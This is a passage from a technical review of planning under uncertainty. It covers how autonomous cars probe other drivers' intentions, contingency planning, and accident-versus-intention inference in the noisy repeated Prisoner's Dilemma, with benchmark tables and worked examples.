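The planner adjusts the actions on all the branches together. If it moves the planned path closer to the driver, the predicted responses of focused and distracted drivers diverge, so the car's later beliefs become more certain and it can choose better actions on each branch. A path far behind the driver has no such effect, because both kinds of driver would carry on as before. In Hu and Fisac's illustration, the car learns less about a driver who prefers the left lane, because its actions have less influence on that driver.

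The fourth step keeps the tree from growing too large. The illustration has two steps with learning and four without, and Zhu and Lin's hybrid planners limit the tree's size in the same way.

Hu and Fisac compared their planner with four others in simulation. All five inferred the driver's hidden state from observations in the same way but planned differently.

| Planner | Does it plan to learn? | Seconds per plan, one human | Seconds per plan, three humans |
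|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit probing | Yes, inside the plan | 0.478 | 4.03 |
| Explicit probing | Yes, through a reward | 0.481 | 4.17 |
| Scenario tree without learning | No | 0.184 | 1.37 |
| Best estimate treated as certain | No | 0.333 | 0.775 |
| Game between car and driver | No | 1.92 | 19.3 |

Each planner ran at several settings, from cautious to bold, with 100 trials per setting. The implicit planner collided in fewer than 15% of trials even at its least cautious setting. Both probing planners had a better trade-off between collisions and driving performance than the three that did not probe. The explicit planner also had few collisions, but it consistently performed worse overall than the implicit one.

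Two trials show where the difference came from. In one, the implicit planner moved the car up along the centre of the road, which revealed the driver's lane preference and left the car room to swerve. When that preference changed after 6 seconds, the car turned sharply and avoided a crash. The three planners that did not probe all collided. In the other trial, the driver was willing to make room. The implicit planner overtook in 6 seconds, but the game-based planner stayed behind for all 10 seconds of the simulation because it never detected that the driver would make room.

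Hu and Fisac also tested the planner at a junction without signals. The driver might expect the car to act in its own interest, expect the worst possible behaviour from it, expect the most helpful behaviour, or ignore it. The planner initially assigned equal probability to all four possibilities. It quickly identified the driver's hidden state and avoided a collision in each of four trials.

The set-up favours probing in some respects. No real people took part, and the simulated drivers came from the same game-theoretic method that the planner used to predict them, so the planner never met a kind of driver it had not considered. The planners also penalised collisions heavily but did not rule them out, and a collision rate anywhere near 15% would be intolerable on a road.

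Computing time is another problem. The simulation advanced in steps of 0.2 seconds, but on a desktop computer the implicit planner needed more than twice that for each plan with one human, and twenty times that with three. The simulation paused while the planner worked, but a real car travelling at 15 m/s would cover about 7 m before a plan with one human was ready, and 60 m before a plan with three. Only the scenario tree without learning could plan within the 0.2 seconds, and only with one human. The 2017 overview had already noted that richer models of people make it harder to generate a robot's behaviour in real time.

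Newer planners produce the same kind of manoeuvre. In *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026), the planner controls a car on a slip road that approaches the merging point at about the same time as a car on the main road. The other driver is either cautious or aggressive, and the planner has no initial information about which. After 0.8 seconds, its car accelerates to draw out a response, although this worsens its short-term performance. When the other driver yields, the planner's belief settles on "cautious" and its car can merge ahead.

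### Planning for an answer that will come anyway

A car can expect to learn without doing anything to bring the answer forward. Contingency planning uses this expectation. The planner prepares one stretch of driving that suits every intention the other driver may have, followed by a separate branch for each. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, review the field and state the central rule:

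action at step k on branch i = action at step k on branch j, for every k before the car can tell i and j apart

Without this rule, the planner would be acting on information it does not yet have.

In an invented example, a car travels at 10 m/s and is 40 m from the narrow bridge. It can brake comfortably at 2.5 m/s², so it needs 20 m to stop and can hold its speed for 2 seconds before it has to decide whether to stop. If the oncoming driver's intention will be clear by then, the car doesn't have to slow down during the part of the plan that both outcomes share. If the intention will take 3 seconds to become clear, the car has to slow to about 8 m/s so that it can still stop comfortably. If the planner allows for 2 seconds but the intention takes 3 to become clear, the car has only 10 m left and must brake twice as hard.

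A planner that does not account for later information about the other driver needs a single path that is safe whether or not that driver gives way, so it must plan to stop. The gentlest way to stop within 40 m is to start braking at once, so after 2 seconds the car has slowed to 7.5 m/s, even if the other driver then gives way.

Zheng and colleagues require the car to be safe on every branch in the tree, however improbable. A branch's probability affects only its weight in the average cost. A 2% chance that the driver refuses hardly changes that average, but the car must still be able to stop if he does. This combines worst-case planning for safety with average-case planning for everything else. It protects the car only against behaviour in the tree, so a misspecified tree is still dangerous.

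The branching time also connects contingency planning to the planners at the junction. If the branches separate after the first step and the planner averages their costs, the result is QMDP. If they stay together until the end of the plan, the car follows the same course of action whatever the other driver's type, and the plan assumes it will learn nothing about that type. Most contingency planners branch somewhere in between, which requires an estimate of when the car will be able to tell the other driver's type.

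Researchers have proposed several ways to choose the branching time. One method picks the moment when the predicted futures differ by more than a set threshold, as an estimate of when the car will be able to tell which one is happening. Another finds the last moment at which the car still has a safe continuation for every possible future, since it must be able to tell them apart by then. A third optimises the branching time along with the path. Zheng and colleagues suggest using the second method to set a safe window and then optimising the branching time within it.

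If a car needs to know another driver's intentions before they would otherwise become clear, it has to slow down or act to reveal them sooner. Zheng and colleagues distinguish passive contingency planning, which takes predictions of other drivers as given, from active contingency planning, which allows the car's own movements to affect what the others do and when their intentions become clear. Active contingency planning can therefore include probes, movements that test what another driver will do.

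A car may learn the intentions of several other drivers at different times. Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, point out that earlier planners of this kind assumed all intentions become clear at the same moment. They simulated a robot that has to pass two people crossing a road, one behind the other. Each person has two possible intentions, and the second starts to move later.

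The planner predicts how its belief about each person will develop and calculates when the entropy of that belief will fall below a threshold. It uses the latest such time across the possible scenarios, so it does not rely on learning quickly. It then branches the plan once for the first person and again for the second. It holds the belief fixed while optimising the path, so the robot does not choose its movements to learn more about the people.

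In 100 pairs of simulations with the same starting conditions, the robot passed both people safely 94% of the time with several branching times and 66% with one. In the 62 runs that both versions completed, several branching times reduced the average cost by 15% and made the robot's control smoother. The average planning time fell from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds, which was still longer than the simulation's 0.2-second step.

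The new method failed in six runs. In some, the robot had not prepared well enough for the second person and stopped with no way past. In others, the solver had not converged, and the robot broke the safety limits. Lechardoy and colleagues write that the older method also fails in most of these difficult cases. But their totals imply that it succeeded in four of the six, so the improvement is large but not uniform.

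Some contingency planners learn from data how traffic behaves. *CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples. The network first generates several possible short stretches of movement for all the vehicles together, and the planner discards those that fail its safety checks. For each remaining stretch, the network generates several continuations, and the planner looks for the path for its own car that scores best on average across them. If no short stretch passes, the car brakes hard. Zhong and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates driving in recorded traffic scenes. Zheng and colleagues note its fixed branching time and equal weighting of the continuations as weaknesses.

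### Fast planners that do not probe

*Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the strongest recent results on nuPlan, although its planner cannot probe other drivers. The planner is built on QMDP, which assumes that after the first step the car will know what other drivers will do, whatever action it took. Here the first step lasts 2 seconds. The car chooses among nine actions (three paths with three sideways positions on each) and looks 8 seconds ahead in 64 sampled futures.

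The assumption makes the calculation very fast. After the first action, each sampled future is a separate problem with nothing hidden, and an ordinary processor can solve many of them in parallel. The table compares this planner with two slower POMDP planners that do not use the QMDP shortcut. The scores are out of 100 and come from simulations in which the other vehicles react.

| Planner | Regular scenes | Random scenes | Hard scenes | Planning time |
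|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Drive | 93.0 | 92.0 | 83.1 | 503 ms |
| HyP-DESPOT | 93.1 | 91.8 | 82.8 | 259 ms |
| Vec-QMDP | 93.2 | 93.0 | 84.2 | 14 ms |

The scores levelled off at about 14 ms of planning time. Vec-QMDP also scored slightly better than HyP-DESPOT on avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign that the shortcut preserves safety.

However, the comparison is a weak test of probing. All three planners received the same predicted paths for the other vehicles, fixed before planning began. The car's planned actions could not change these predictions, so even a planner that valued information could not plan a nudge to draw out a response. In the benchmark's other mode, the vehicles replay recorded paths, so a probe could not produce a reaction even in the simulation itself. The results show that a car can drive well in these scenes without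 probing, but not how much probing might have helped.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their planner cannot fully capture active information gathering. They also tested a version with an added reward for reducing entropy on RockSample, a standard problem in which a rover has to find out which rocks are worth collecting. It scored 16.8 and took 4.2 ms, while DESPOT, a leading POMDP planner, scored 13.4 and took 661 ms. So an explicit reward can make up for some of what QMDP leaves out. On the road, though, the reward would help a car test what other drivers will do only if its predictions of those drivers also responded to its actions.

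Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, use a more selective rule for a different kind of ignorance. Their car may fail to recognise an object ahead and can ask a larger AI model in the cloud, but asking takes time and computing power. To decide whether to ask, the planner simulates its next moves in several plausible versions of the scene and calculates

expected planning gain = average over plausible scenes of [(cost of cautious plan − cost of best plan for that scene) / cost of cautious plan]

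For example, suppose the cautious plan has a cost of 10, and knowing the scene would reduce this to 6 in half the cases and leave it unchanged in the rest. The expected cost falls to 8, a gain of 20%. The car asks only if the gain sufficiently exceeds the costs of the query and the delay, and it expects an answer before reaching the object. This avoids the difficulty with entropy at the junction, because an object that would not change the plan yields no gain, however uncertain the car is about it.

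On a simulated route of about 110 m with four unknown objects, a car that chose when to query made two queries and finished in 22.4 seconds on average. A car that queried every 5 seconds made four queries and took 24.1 seconds, and one that never queried took 25.9. In another test, the car came up behind an unfamiliar vehicle moving at 4 m/s. With fixed query times, it followed the vehicle to the end. The selective car queried again at the right moment, overtook and finished 26% sooner. With one unknown object or none, the car with fixed query times was slightly faster.

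The rule has so far covered only what an object is and where it is. Chen and colleagues leave drivers' intentions to future work. Asking a computer is also easier to justify than testing a driver, because it doesn't disturb anyone else on the road.

### When replanning is enough

A car that replans many times a second keeps receiving new observations, and some of them will reveal another driver's intention without a probe. The junction example gives a rough idea of when these observations are enough. Suppose that on each turn the car hangs back, there is now a probability r that the driver's type becomes clear, whichever type he is. A planner that hangs back until it knows the type expects 6.8 − 0.5/r points, while one that edges forward at once still expects 5.8.

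Waiting is therefore better than probing when r is above one half, so QMDP makes the best choice in that range, although it waits forever when r is zero. Even at r = 0.2, its expected score is 4.3 points, which is less than probing would yield but more than twice the value of the detour. This may help explain why planners that do not probe do so well in ordinary traffic, where drivers often show what they intend by braking or speeding up before anyone else has to commit.

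But replanning does not help if the other driver reveals nothing until the car acts. Hu and Fisac's game-based planner had time for 50 new plans while it stayed behind a driver who would have let it pass. Each plan started from much the same evidence, so the car stayed where it was. Merging into dense traffic can be similar, because drivers on the main road have little reason to show whether they would open a gap until a car starts to merge. Probing seems most likely to help in such stand-offs, which are probably a small part of a benchmark drawn from everyday driving.

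### What a probe costs the other driver

When a car nudges into a lane, the other driver may have to brake or accept a smaller gap, while the car gets most of the benefit. Planners usually ignore the effect on the other driver. Hu and Fisac's objective covers the car's own performance, although they suggest that engineers could extend it to other people's interests. Suppose that edging forward at the junction leaves the other driver c points worse off, and the planner counts that loss in full. Edging forward is then worth 5.8 − c, so the planner should take the detour if c is above 3.8, but a planner that ignores c will still edge forward.

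The danger is also greatest with distracted drivers, whom the car most needs to identify. A focused driver sees the nudge and makes room, but a distracted one may not see it, and the car detects this only by moving into that driver's path.

A probe may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) describes a merging car that estimates whether the other driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative. After the first probe, the car's estimate shifts towards "aggressive". The car continues to probe, the driver yields, and "cooperative" becomes the most likely type. The paper describes the probing as both revealing and influencing the driver's intention to yield.

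If the driver's type is fixed, yielding is evidence that he was cooperative all along. But if he yielded because the car kept pushing in, his yielding shows only that pressure worked, and the car should not rely on him to make room later without pressure. A planner that treats every response as evidence of a fixed type will overestimate how willing people are to give way.

One safeguard is to make the car more cautious while it is unsure of the other driver's character. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, plan the probes and the safety limits together. The limits apply to the average of the worst outcomes and relax as the car becomes more certain, so it has to begin with gentler probes. Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse their planner does, in expectation, than one that already knows the driver's character. The bound depends on how much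 ambiguity remains and on the solver's errors. It covers only the car's own performance, so a separate limit would be needed on the burden to the driver being tested.

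## Accident or intention in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

So far, planners have assumed that other drivers did what they meant to do, but a driver who means to give way may brake too late, and one who means to push in may stall. A driver who deliberately refused to give way will probably refuse again, whereas an accidental failure to give way has no bearing on the next meeting.

Researchers often study this problem in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose in every round, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, a player's score for the round is:

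| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting scores more in any single round, whatever the other player does. But two players who cooperate get 3 points each, while two who defect get only 1, so players have a reason to cooperate if they expect the other to retaliate against a defection in later rounds. In the noisy version, each intended move has a chance ε of turning into its opposite. The score depends on the actual move, and neither player can see what the other intended.

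Uncertainty about the accidents is aleatory, because nothing the player can observe will predict the next one. Uncertainty about the other player's intentions, and the policy behind them, is epistemic. A player that mistakes accidents for hostility starts feuds, and the opposite mistake invites exploitation.

### Forgiving at a fixed rate

Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Without noise, two Tit-for-Tat players always cooperate. With noise, one accidental defection makes them take turns defecting until another accident either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. In the long run the four possible results of a round are equally common, so each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points. This holds however small ε is, because rarer accidents disrupt cooperation less often but also take longer to restore it. Molander (1985)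 also shows, in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, that Tit-for-Tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

Molander's remedy is some unconditional generosity, which need not expose a player to exploitation. In the version now called Generous Tit-for-Tat, the player still cooperates after an opponent's defection with a fixed probability g. An opponent that defects once gains 2 points in that round, but loses 3 points in the next if the generous player retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − g. Ignoring accidents, the opponent therefore gains on average from defecting only if g is above one third.

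At ε = 0.10, two players with the same policy would average these scores:

| Policy of both players | Points per round |
|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 2.25 |
| Forgive 10% of defections | 2.52 |
| Forgive a third of defections | 2.74 |
| Always mean to cooperate | 2.89 |

In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that noise also made human participants cooperate less when their partner followed strict Tit-for-Tat. They too recommend generosity.

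Fixed forgiveness is a kind of noise model. The player forgives the same share g of defections whether its partner has reliably cooperated for a hundred rounds or defected in all of them. This works well if the designer chose a suitable g, but the player learns nothing about its partner.

### Waiting to see whether it happens again

Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, instead try to judge which defections are accidents. They begin with a British officer's story from the trenches. During an informal peace, a salvo from the German side landed near his men, and a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blame the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau suggest that the apology was convincing because it fitted the German infantry's past behaviour.

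Their program, DBS, describes the other player with four rules, one for each possible result of the previous round. It starts by assuming that the other player follows Tit-for-Tat, and it adopts a new fixed rule when the other player responds the same way several times running in the same situation. If a later move breaks a learned rule, DBS keeps using the rule and counts the violations. A single move that fits the rule resets the count to zero. When the count passes a threshold (4 in their best version), DBS treats the other player's behaviour as having changed.

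Averaging past moves would be less reliable, because accidents sometimes come close together. With 10% noise and 200 rounds, Au and Nau calculate an 84% chance of two accidents in a row at some point and a 16% chance of three. An average that gives more weight to recent moves could shift enough to end a good partnership.

They entered nine versions of DBS in a 2005 tournament with 165 programs, 200 rounds per game and 10% noise. Seven finished in the top ten. The best came third, behind two programs that each had 19 accomplices. The accomplices identified their leader by a prearranged series of moves, then let it exploit them and defected against everyone else. The table compares the best version of DBS with Tit-for-Tat and Tit-for-Two-Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. Its last two columns cover games against the 105 programs outside such teams.

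| Program | Rank | Average score per game | Both cooperated | Cooperated while the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best DBS | 3 | 408.0 | 54% | 15% |
| Tit-for-Two-Tats | 30 | 388.4 | 55% | 20% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 33 | 388.2 | 33% | 20% |

DBS maintained cooperation about as often as the more lenient policy but lost less to programs that kept defecting. Its lead of about 0.1 points per round was modest but enough to gain it nearly 30 places.

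Au and Nau acknowledge that a "hypocrite" could exploit their program by cooperating most of the time and defecting occasionally. Each defection looks like an accident, and the hypocrite's next cooperative move resets the count. A player that knew ε could still detect the hypocrite by counting its defections over many rounds. Suppose the hypocrite means to defect in 10% of rounds, at random, and accidents flip 10% of its moves. It will then defect in about 18% of rounds, or 36 times in 200, whereas a player that always meant to cooperate would defect about 20 times. Accidents alone would very rarely produce 36 defections, even though no single defection can be shown to be intentional.

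### Treating intentions as hidden

*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) builds the distinction between accident and intention into a POMDP. The hidden state is the pair of moves the players intended, and the observation is the pair they played. If both players mean to cooperate and each move is flipped with probability ε = 0.10, the agent sees mutual cooperation with probability 0.81, a defection by only one player with probability 0.09 for each player, and mutual defection with probability 0.01. The agent knows these probabilities from the start, but it has to learn how the opponent's next intention depends on the previous round. It does this by keeping counts, which start out equal for every possibility.

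They compare this agent with a simpler MDP-based agent that treats the observed moves as the state. The simpler agent also learns how the opponent tends to respond, but it cannot represent the possibility that the opponent meant to cooperate and failed.

Both agents choose actions by active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience. Each scores a plan roughly as follows:

score of a plan = expected value of the results + information about the current state + information about how the opponent responds

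The last two terms reward learning, much like the explicit reward that some cars use when probing other drivers.

### When a defection looks like an accident

Let p be the agent's probability, before it sees the move, that the opponent means to cooperate. If the opponent then defects, Bayes' rule gives

P(meant to cooperate | defected) = εp / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)]

The probability that a defection was accidental is above one half when p exceeds 1 − ε. With ε at 0.10 and p at 0.95, it is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045), or 0.68, so an accident is the more probable explanation. With p at 0.85 it is 0.39, so the defection is more likely to be deliberate, even though the opponent usually means to cooperate.

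For a given p, more noise makes a defection easier to excuse. At ε = 0.05, accident and intention are equally probable when the prior is 0.95. But noise also lowers the prior an agent can learn. After 500 rounds between two intention-inferring agents, the prior following mutual cooperation was 0.954 at ε = 0.05 and 0.907 at ε = 0.10, both just high enough to forgive. At ε = 0.15 it was 0.761, well below the 0.85 needed.

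The rule identifies the more probable cause, but that doesn't always determine the best response. If retaliation would start a long feud, forgiving may be better even when the probability of an accident is 0.39. The agent chooses among whole plans. Mahadew and Shock use the rule to explain when the agent comes to consider intention more likely than accident.

An agent that looks at several rounds together can tolerate more. Suppose it sees k defections in h rounds. Mahadew and Shock compare two explanations: either the opponent meant to cooperate in every round, which has prior probability pʰ, or it meant to defect in every round, to which they give the rest. The agent attributes the defections to noise if

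k < ½ × [h + ln(pʰ / (1 − pʰ)) / ln((1 − ε) / ε)]

When the two explanations start out equally likely, the h inside the brackets sets the limit at half the rounds. The other term raises or lowers this limit according to the prior, and matters less when noise is low because each move is then good evidence of intention. For the agents playing each other, with h = 5, the agent forgives up to two defections at every noise level in the table. The last column gives the chance that it mistakes a fully cooperative opponent for a hostile one, which equals the chance of the opposite mistake.

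| ε | Learned p | Chance of five cooperative intentions (p⁵) | Chance of misjudging the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.954 | 79% | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 0.907 | 61% | 0.9% |
| 0.15 | 0.761 | 26% | 2.7% |

At all three noise levels, five rounds are enough to tell a fully cooperative opponent from a fully hostile one. But the chance that the opponent intends to cooperate in all five rounds falls below one half as ε rises from 0.10 to 0.15. Mahadew and Shock conclude that cooperation then collapses because hostile intent has become more probable, even though the agent can still recognise accidents.

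This test leaves out opponents that mean to defect once or twice. With ε = 0.10, p = 0.907 and two defections in five rounds, the probability that all five intentions were cooperative is 93% if only the two extreme explanations are considered, but 26% if each intention can vary independently. In the independent case, the probability is just under 50% even after a single defection. An appendix reports that allowing for such mixtures lowers the limit by at most one defection, but on these figures the limit drops from two to zero.

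There are also reasons to doubt that p⁵ governs the collapse. Mahadew and Shock found that it closely matched the rate of mutual cooperation at all three noise levels, but they caution that three points can't establish the relationship. If it held generally, agents that plan further ahead should cooperate less. At ε = 0.10, the formula gives a 0.38 chance that cooperative intent lasts ten rounds. But with settings chosen by search, agents planning ten rounds ahead cooperated in 74% of rounds, the same as agents planning five ahead.

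### Playing Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift

In the main experiments, each agent played 5,000 rounds in each of 30 runs. Against Tit-for-Tat at ε = 0.10, the intention-inferring agent and its opponent both cooperated in 70% of rounds. When Mahadew and Shock removed the two terms that reward learning, neither the intention-inferring agent nor the simpler one exceeded 20%, and the intention-inferring agent did slightly worse.

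The learning terms matter because the agent starts with no reason to think that cooperation will be returned. Between about rounds 15 and 25, the agent expects to learn much more about Tit-for-Tat by cooperating than by defecting, and its probability of cooperating rises to about 0.9. Once it has learned the policy, the information terms fall to nearly zero and the expected payoffs are enough to keep it cooperating.

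The simpler agent never settles in this way. According to Mahadew and Shock, its information terms keep responding to accidental flips as if it could learn something about them. The agent treats randomness as ignorance, which is the reverse of the noise model's mistake. As a diagnostic, they suggest that if an agent's drive to learn never dies down in unchanging surroundings, its model has probably mixed the two kinds of uncertainty.

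The effect on the score is much smaller than the effect on cooperation. The first two rows below show the results for the settings chosen for the main experiments. These results come from the search for settings, which used five runs of 1,000 rounds. The last row shows what a player would get if it always meant to cooperate and learned nothing.

| Player against Tit-for-Tat, ε = 0.10 | Points per round | Both cooperated |
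|---|---|---|
| Intention-inferring agent | 2.57 | 63% |
| Simpler agent | 2.57 | 57% |
| Always means to cooperate | 2.64 | 74% |

The two agents' scores differed by at most 0.05 points per round at every level of noise in this search. Mahadew and Shock report a consistent advantage for the intention-inferring agent in the longer main experiments, but it appears small in these figures. Rates of mutual cooperation exaggerate the difference because a player that exploits Tit-for-Tat in one round and suffers its retaliation in the next scores 5 and then 0. That averages 2.5, which is not much less than either agent achieved. Always meaning to cooperate is the best policy against Tit-for-Tat at this level of noise, so neither agent could have gained much by judging each defection better.

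The comparison is also uneven, because only the intention-inferring agent knew ε. Mahadew and Shock argue that this agent's structure matters more than its knowledge of ε, since the simpler agent's model has no hidden intention to apply ε to. But they also say that the simpler agent recovers much of the advantage if its prior reflects the noise, with some bias in what it learns. They leave a fuller comparison with an agent that knows ε to future work.

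An agent gains more from learning if it doesn't know which policy it faces. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift repeats its last move if that move scored 3 or 5 and switches otherwise. If an accident leads it to defect against a steady cooperator, it scores 5 and keeps defecting. If it faces a steady defector, it alternates between cooperating and defecting, and the defector scores 5 and 1 in turn. At ε = 0.10, the long-run scores are:

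| Player's policy | Against Tit-for-Tat | Against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Always mean to cooperate | 2.64 | 1.65 |
| Always mean to defect | 1.60 | 2.85 |

If the two opponents are equally likely and the player has to commit to one of these policies, the better choice averages 2.23 points per round. If the player knows which opponent it faces, it averages 2.75. Over 5,000 rounds the difference is about 2,600 points, far more than the player would lose in a few dozen rounds of testing.

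In the experiments, both agents learned to exploit Win-Stay, Lose-Shift at every noise level above zero. Mutual cooperation collapsed, but the agents' scores stayed high. The simpler agent scored slightly more because the intention-inferring agent excused defections for longer before it began to exploit its opponent.

Inferring intentions made little difference in the Stag Hunt, where each player scores most when both cooperate. A player in this game has no reason to exploit a cooperative partner, so knowing whether a defection was deliberate changes its best response less often. Without noise-free knowledge of intentions, both agents gradually cooperated less as accidents became more frequent.

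### When both players infer intentions

When accidents were rare (ε = 0.05), two intention-inferring agents cooperated more than two simpler agents did. At ε = 0.10, the two pairs cooperated about equally often. Between 0.10 and 0.15, the intention-inferring agents' rate of mutual cooperation fell to 25%, and their scores dropped below those of the simpler agents, whose cooperation declined gradually. Near this threshold, cooperation held in some runs and collapsed in others.

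Mahadew and Shock trace the collapse to a chain of correct inferences. An accident, or several close together, persuades one agent that the other is hostile, so it defects on purpose. The other agent correctly recognises this as deliberate and retaliates, which confirms the first agent's suspicion. Both count these defections, so each expects less cooperation and forgives less. Tit-for-Tat avoids this cycle because its policy stays the same whatever the other agent does.

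Each agent also assumes that the other's policy is fixed, but both policies are changing. Faster updating makes this problem worse. In the search for settings, agents that planned five rounds ahead at ε = 0.10 cooperated in 74% of rounds if they updated their model of the opponent every 50 rounds, but in only 24% if they updated it every 10. Against Tit-for-Tat, both agents did better with updates every 5 or 10 rounds.

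Mahadew and Shock attribute the collapse to accurate inference, but when they tested three different initial beliefs about the opponent, they found that it depends heavily on which one the agents start with. The last row of the table gives the rate for two players who always mean to cooperate, which is (1 − ε)² because at least one player defects by accident in the remaining rounds.

| Initial belief about the opponent | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 |
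|---|---|---|---|
| All responses equally likely | 79% | 62% | 26% |
| Likely to return cooperation | 87% | 80% | 71% |
| Likely to defect | 89% | 71% | 14% |
| Both always mean to cooperate | 90% | 81% | 72% |

Agents that initially expected reciprocity lost hardly any cooperation beyond what accidents made unavoidable, even at ε = 0.15. They used the same inference method as the agents whose cooperation collapsed. Their favourable starting belief apparently kept early accidents from setting off the spiral, and each agent's cooperation then gave the other good reason to keep that belief. The result doesn't show how such agents would fare against an opponent that set out to exploit them.

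### Tests that cannot be undone

To learn another agent's policy, an agent may have to defect and see how the other responds. If the other plays Tit-for-Tat, the agent can repair the damage by cooperating again. But some opponents, such as grim-trigger players, cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect forever.

Chakraborty and Stone (2008), in *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries*, compare a grim-trigger player with one that always cooperates. The two behave identically as long as the agent cooperates, so the agent can tell them apart only by defecting. If its opponent is a grim-trigger player, the agent then loses any chance of further cooperation. No learner can therefore play optimally against both opponents unless it can start again.

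Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and has no noise. Cooperating throughout earns 300 points against either opponent. Defecting in every round earns 500 against the player that always cooperates, but only 5 + 99 = 104 against the grim-trigger player. Defecting to test the opponent is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of facing the player that always cooperates is above 49.5%. At 40%, the agent should cooperate without finding out which opponent it faces.

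As at the junction, the amount of information a test provides is a poor guide to whether it is worth making. If the alternative to the unconditional cooperator were Tit-for-Tat, one defection would resolve the same 0.97 bits of uncertainty. The agent could then cooperate again, scoring 5 and 0 in the two rounds instead of 3 and 3. The test would therefore lose 1 point, compared with 196 against the grim-trigger player.

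A planner can account for this by following each possible response through the rest of the game. In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, Carmel and Markovitch (1997) found that exploration could significantly improve the results of an agent that learns models of its opponents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Carmel and Markovitch (1998) described an agent that keeps a distribution over several models of its opponent and values each action for both its long-run payoff and the knowledge it provides. This agent did better than agents that explored in other ways. They returned to exploration strategies in *Exploration Strategies for Model-based Learning in Multi-agent Systems* (1999). If one of the models is a grim-trigger player, planning far enough ahead will show what the agent could lose by defecting. Otherwise, the agent may defect as a test without accounting for that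 risk.

Some learning methods make the agent more likely to take this risk. In one version of Chakraborty and Stone's algorithm, the agent assumes that in any situation it has not yet seen, the opponent will make the move that is best for the agent. This assumption leads it to explore, and so to defect against a grim-trigger player. The algorithm is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the agent can always return to earlier situations, and it cannot do so after defecting against a grim-trigger player.

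*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test scenarios for groups of learning agents, includes a similar choice. One partner retaliates forever after a single defection, and another tolerates one defection but not two. An agent that knew it had met the more tolerant partner could gain by defecting once, but it doesn't know, so the paper recommends cooperating. With the payoffs used here, defecting once gains 2 points, but with the stricter partner it also loses 2 points in every later round. If 20 rounds remain afterwards, defecting is worthwhile only when the chance of having met the stricter partner is below 5%.

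Accidents weaken the case for caution, because the agent will eventually test the opponent by accident anyway. At ε = 0.10, an agent that always means to cooperate will defect by accident after about ten rounds on average, and a grim-trigger player will then stop cooperating for good. The agent therefore has less future cooperation to protect, though it still does better to wait if it thinks the opponent is probably unforgiving.

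An agent can also take more risks when it will meet many opponents of the same kind. Chakraborty and Stone give the example of an auctioneer who sells one item after another to a pool of bidders. Each encounter starts with no history of play, but the agent keeps what it has learned. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds with each opponent, without noise, and believes there is a 10% chance that they all cooperate unconditionally and a 90% chance that they are all grim-trigger players. Testing a single opponent gains 20 points in the first case and loses 16 in the second, for an average loss of 12.4. If the agent will meet 50 of them, it gains 1,000 points in the first case and still loses only 16 in the second, because it cooperates with the other 49. The average is then a gain of about 86 points. If the opponents tell one another what they have seen, however, the agent may lose the cooperation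 of all 50.

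## Finding a route among agents with unknown goals: thirteen planners compared

Players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma face the same choice in every round, so they can test an opponent early and use what they learn for the rest of the game. An agent crossing a crowded floor has less time, and may pass or collide with another agent before working out where it is going. Zhu and Lin compared thirteen planners in this situation, with 2 to 50 agents. Their results roughly indicate how much a planner gains from passive learning and how much more it could gain by planning to learn.

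The agents move on a grid with a few obstacles. At each step, every agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. The planner controls one agent and tries to bring it to its goal quickly and without a collision. It observes every agent's position but not the other agents' goals.

Here an agent's type is its goal. At the start, the planner considers every empty cell equally likely to be another agent's goal, which gives 30 types on the smallest map and 818 for each of the other 49 agents on the largest. It assumes that the others take a shortest path to their goals, apart from a very rare random move, so if an agent steps left, Bayes' rule removes nearly all the probability from goals on its right.

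In this model, the other agents behave the same way wherever the planner goes, so the planner cannot probe their goals as it probed the driver's type at the junction. Planning over future beliefs can still help, because the planner can delay a choice until it expects to know more, as in contingency planning. The experiment therefore tests whether it helps to anticipate what one will learn, but not whether it helps to probe.

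### Three stages of lookahead

Zhu and Lin fit their planners into one scheme with up to three stages:

1. For n steps, the planner simulates everyone's moves and revises its belief after each one.
2. For m more steps, it continues the simulation with the belief frozen.
3. It then estimates the value of the position it has reached, for example from the distance to its goal.

The full belief planner uses only the first stage, and the noise model uses only the second. QMDP uses neither, relying instead on an estimate that assumes the agents' types are known.

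Zhu and Lin prove that each step in the first stage multiplies the largest possible error in the later values by at most the discount factor. At a discount of 0.9, ten such steps leave at most 35% of the error. Extra steps in the second stage reduce only the error of the final estimate. As more are added, the result approaches the value of a world in which the planner never learns anything more.

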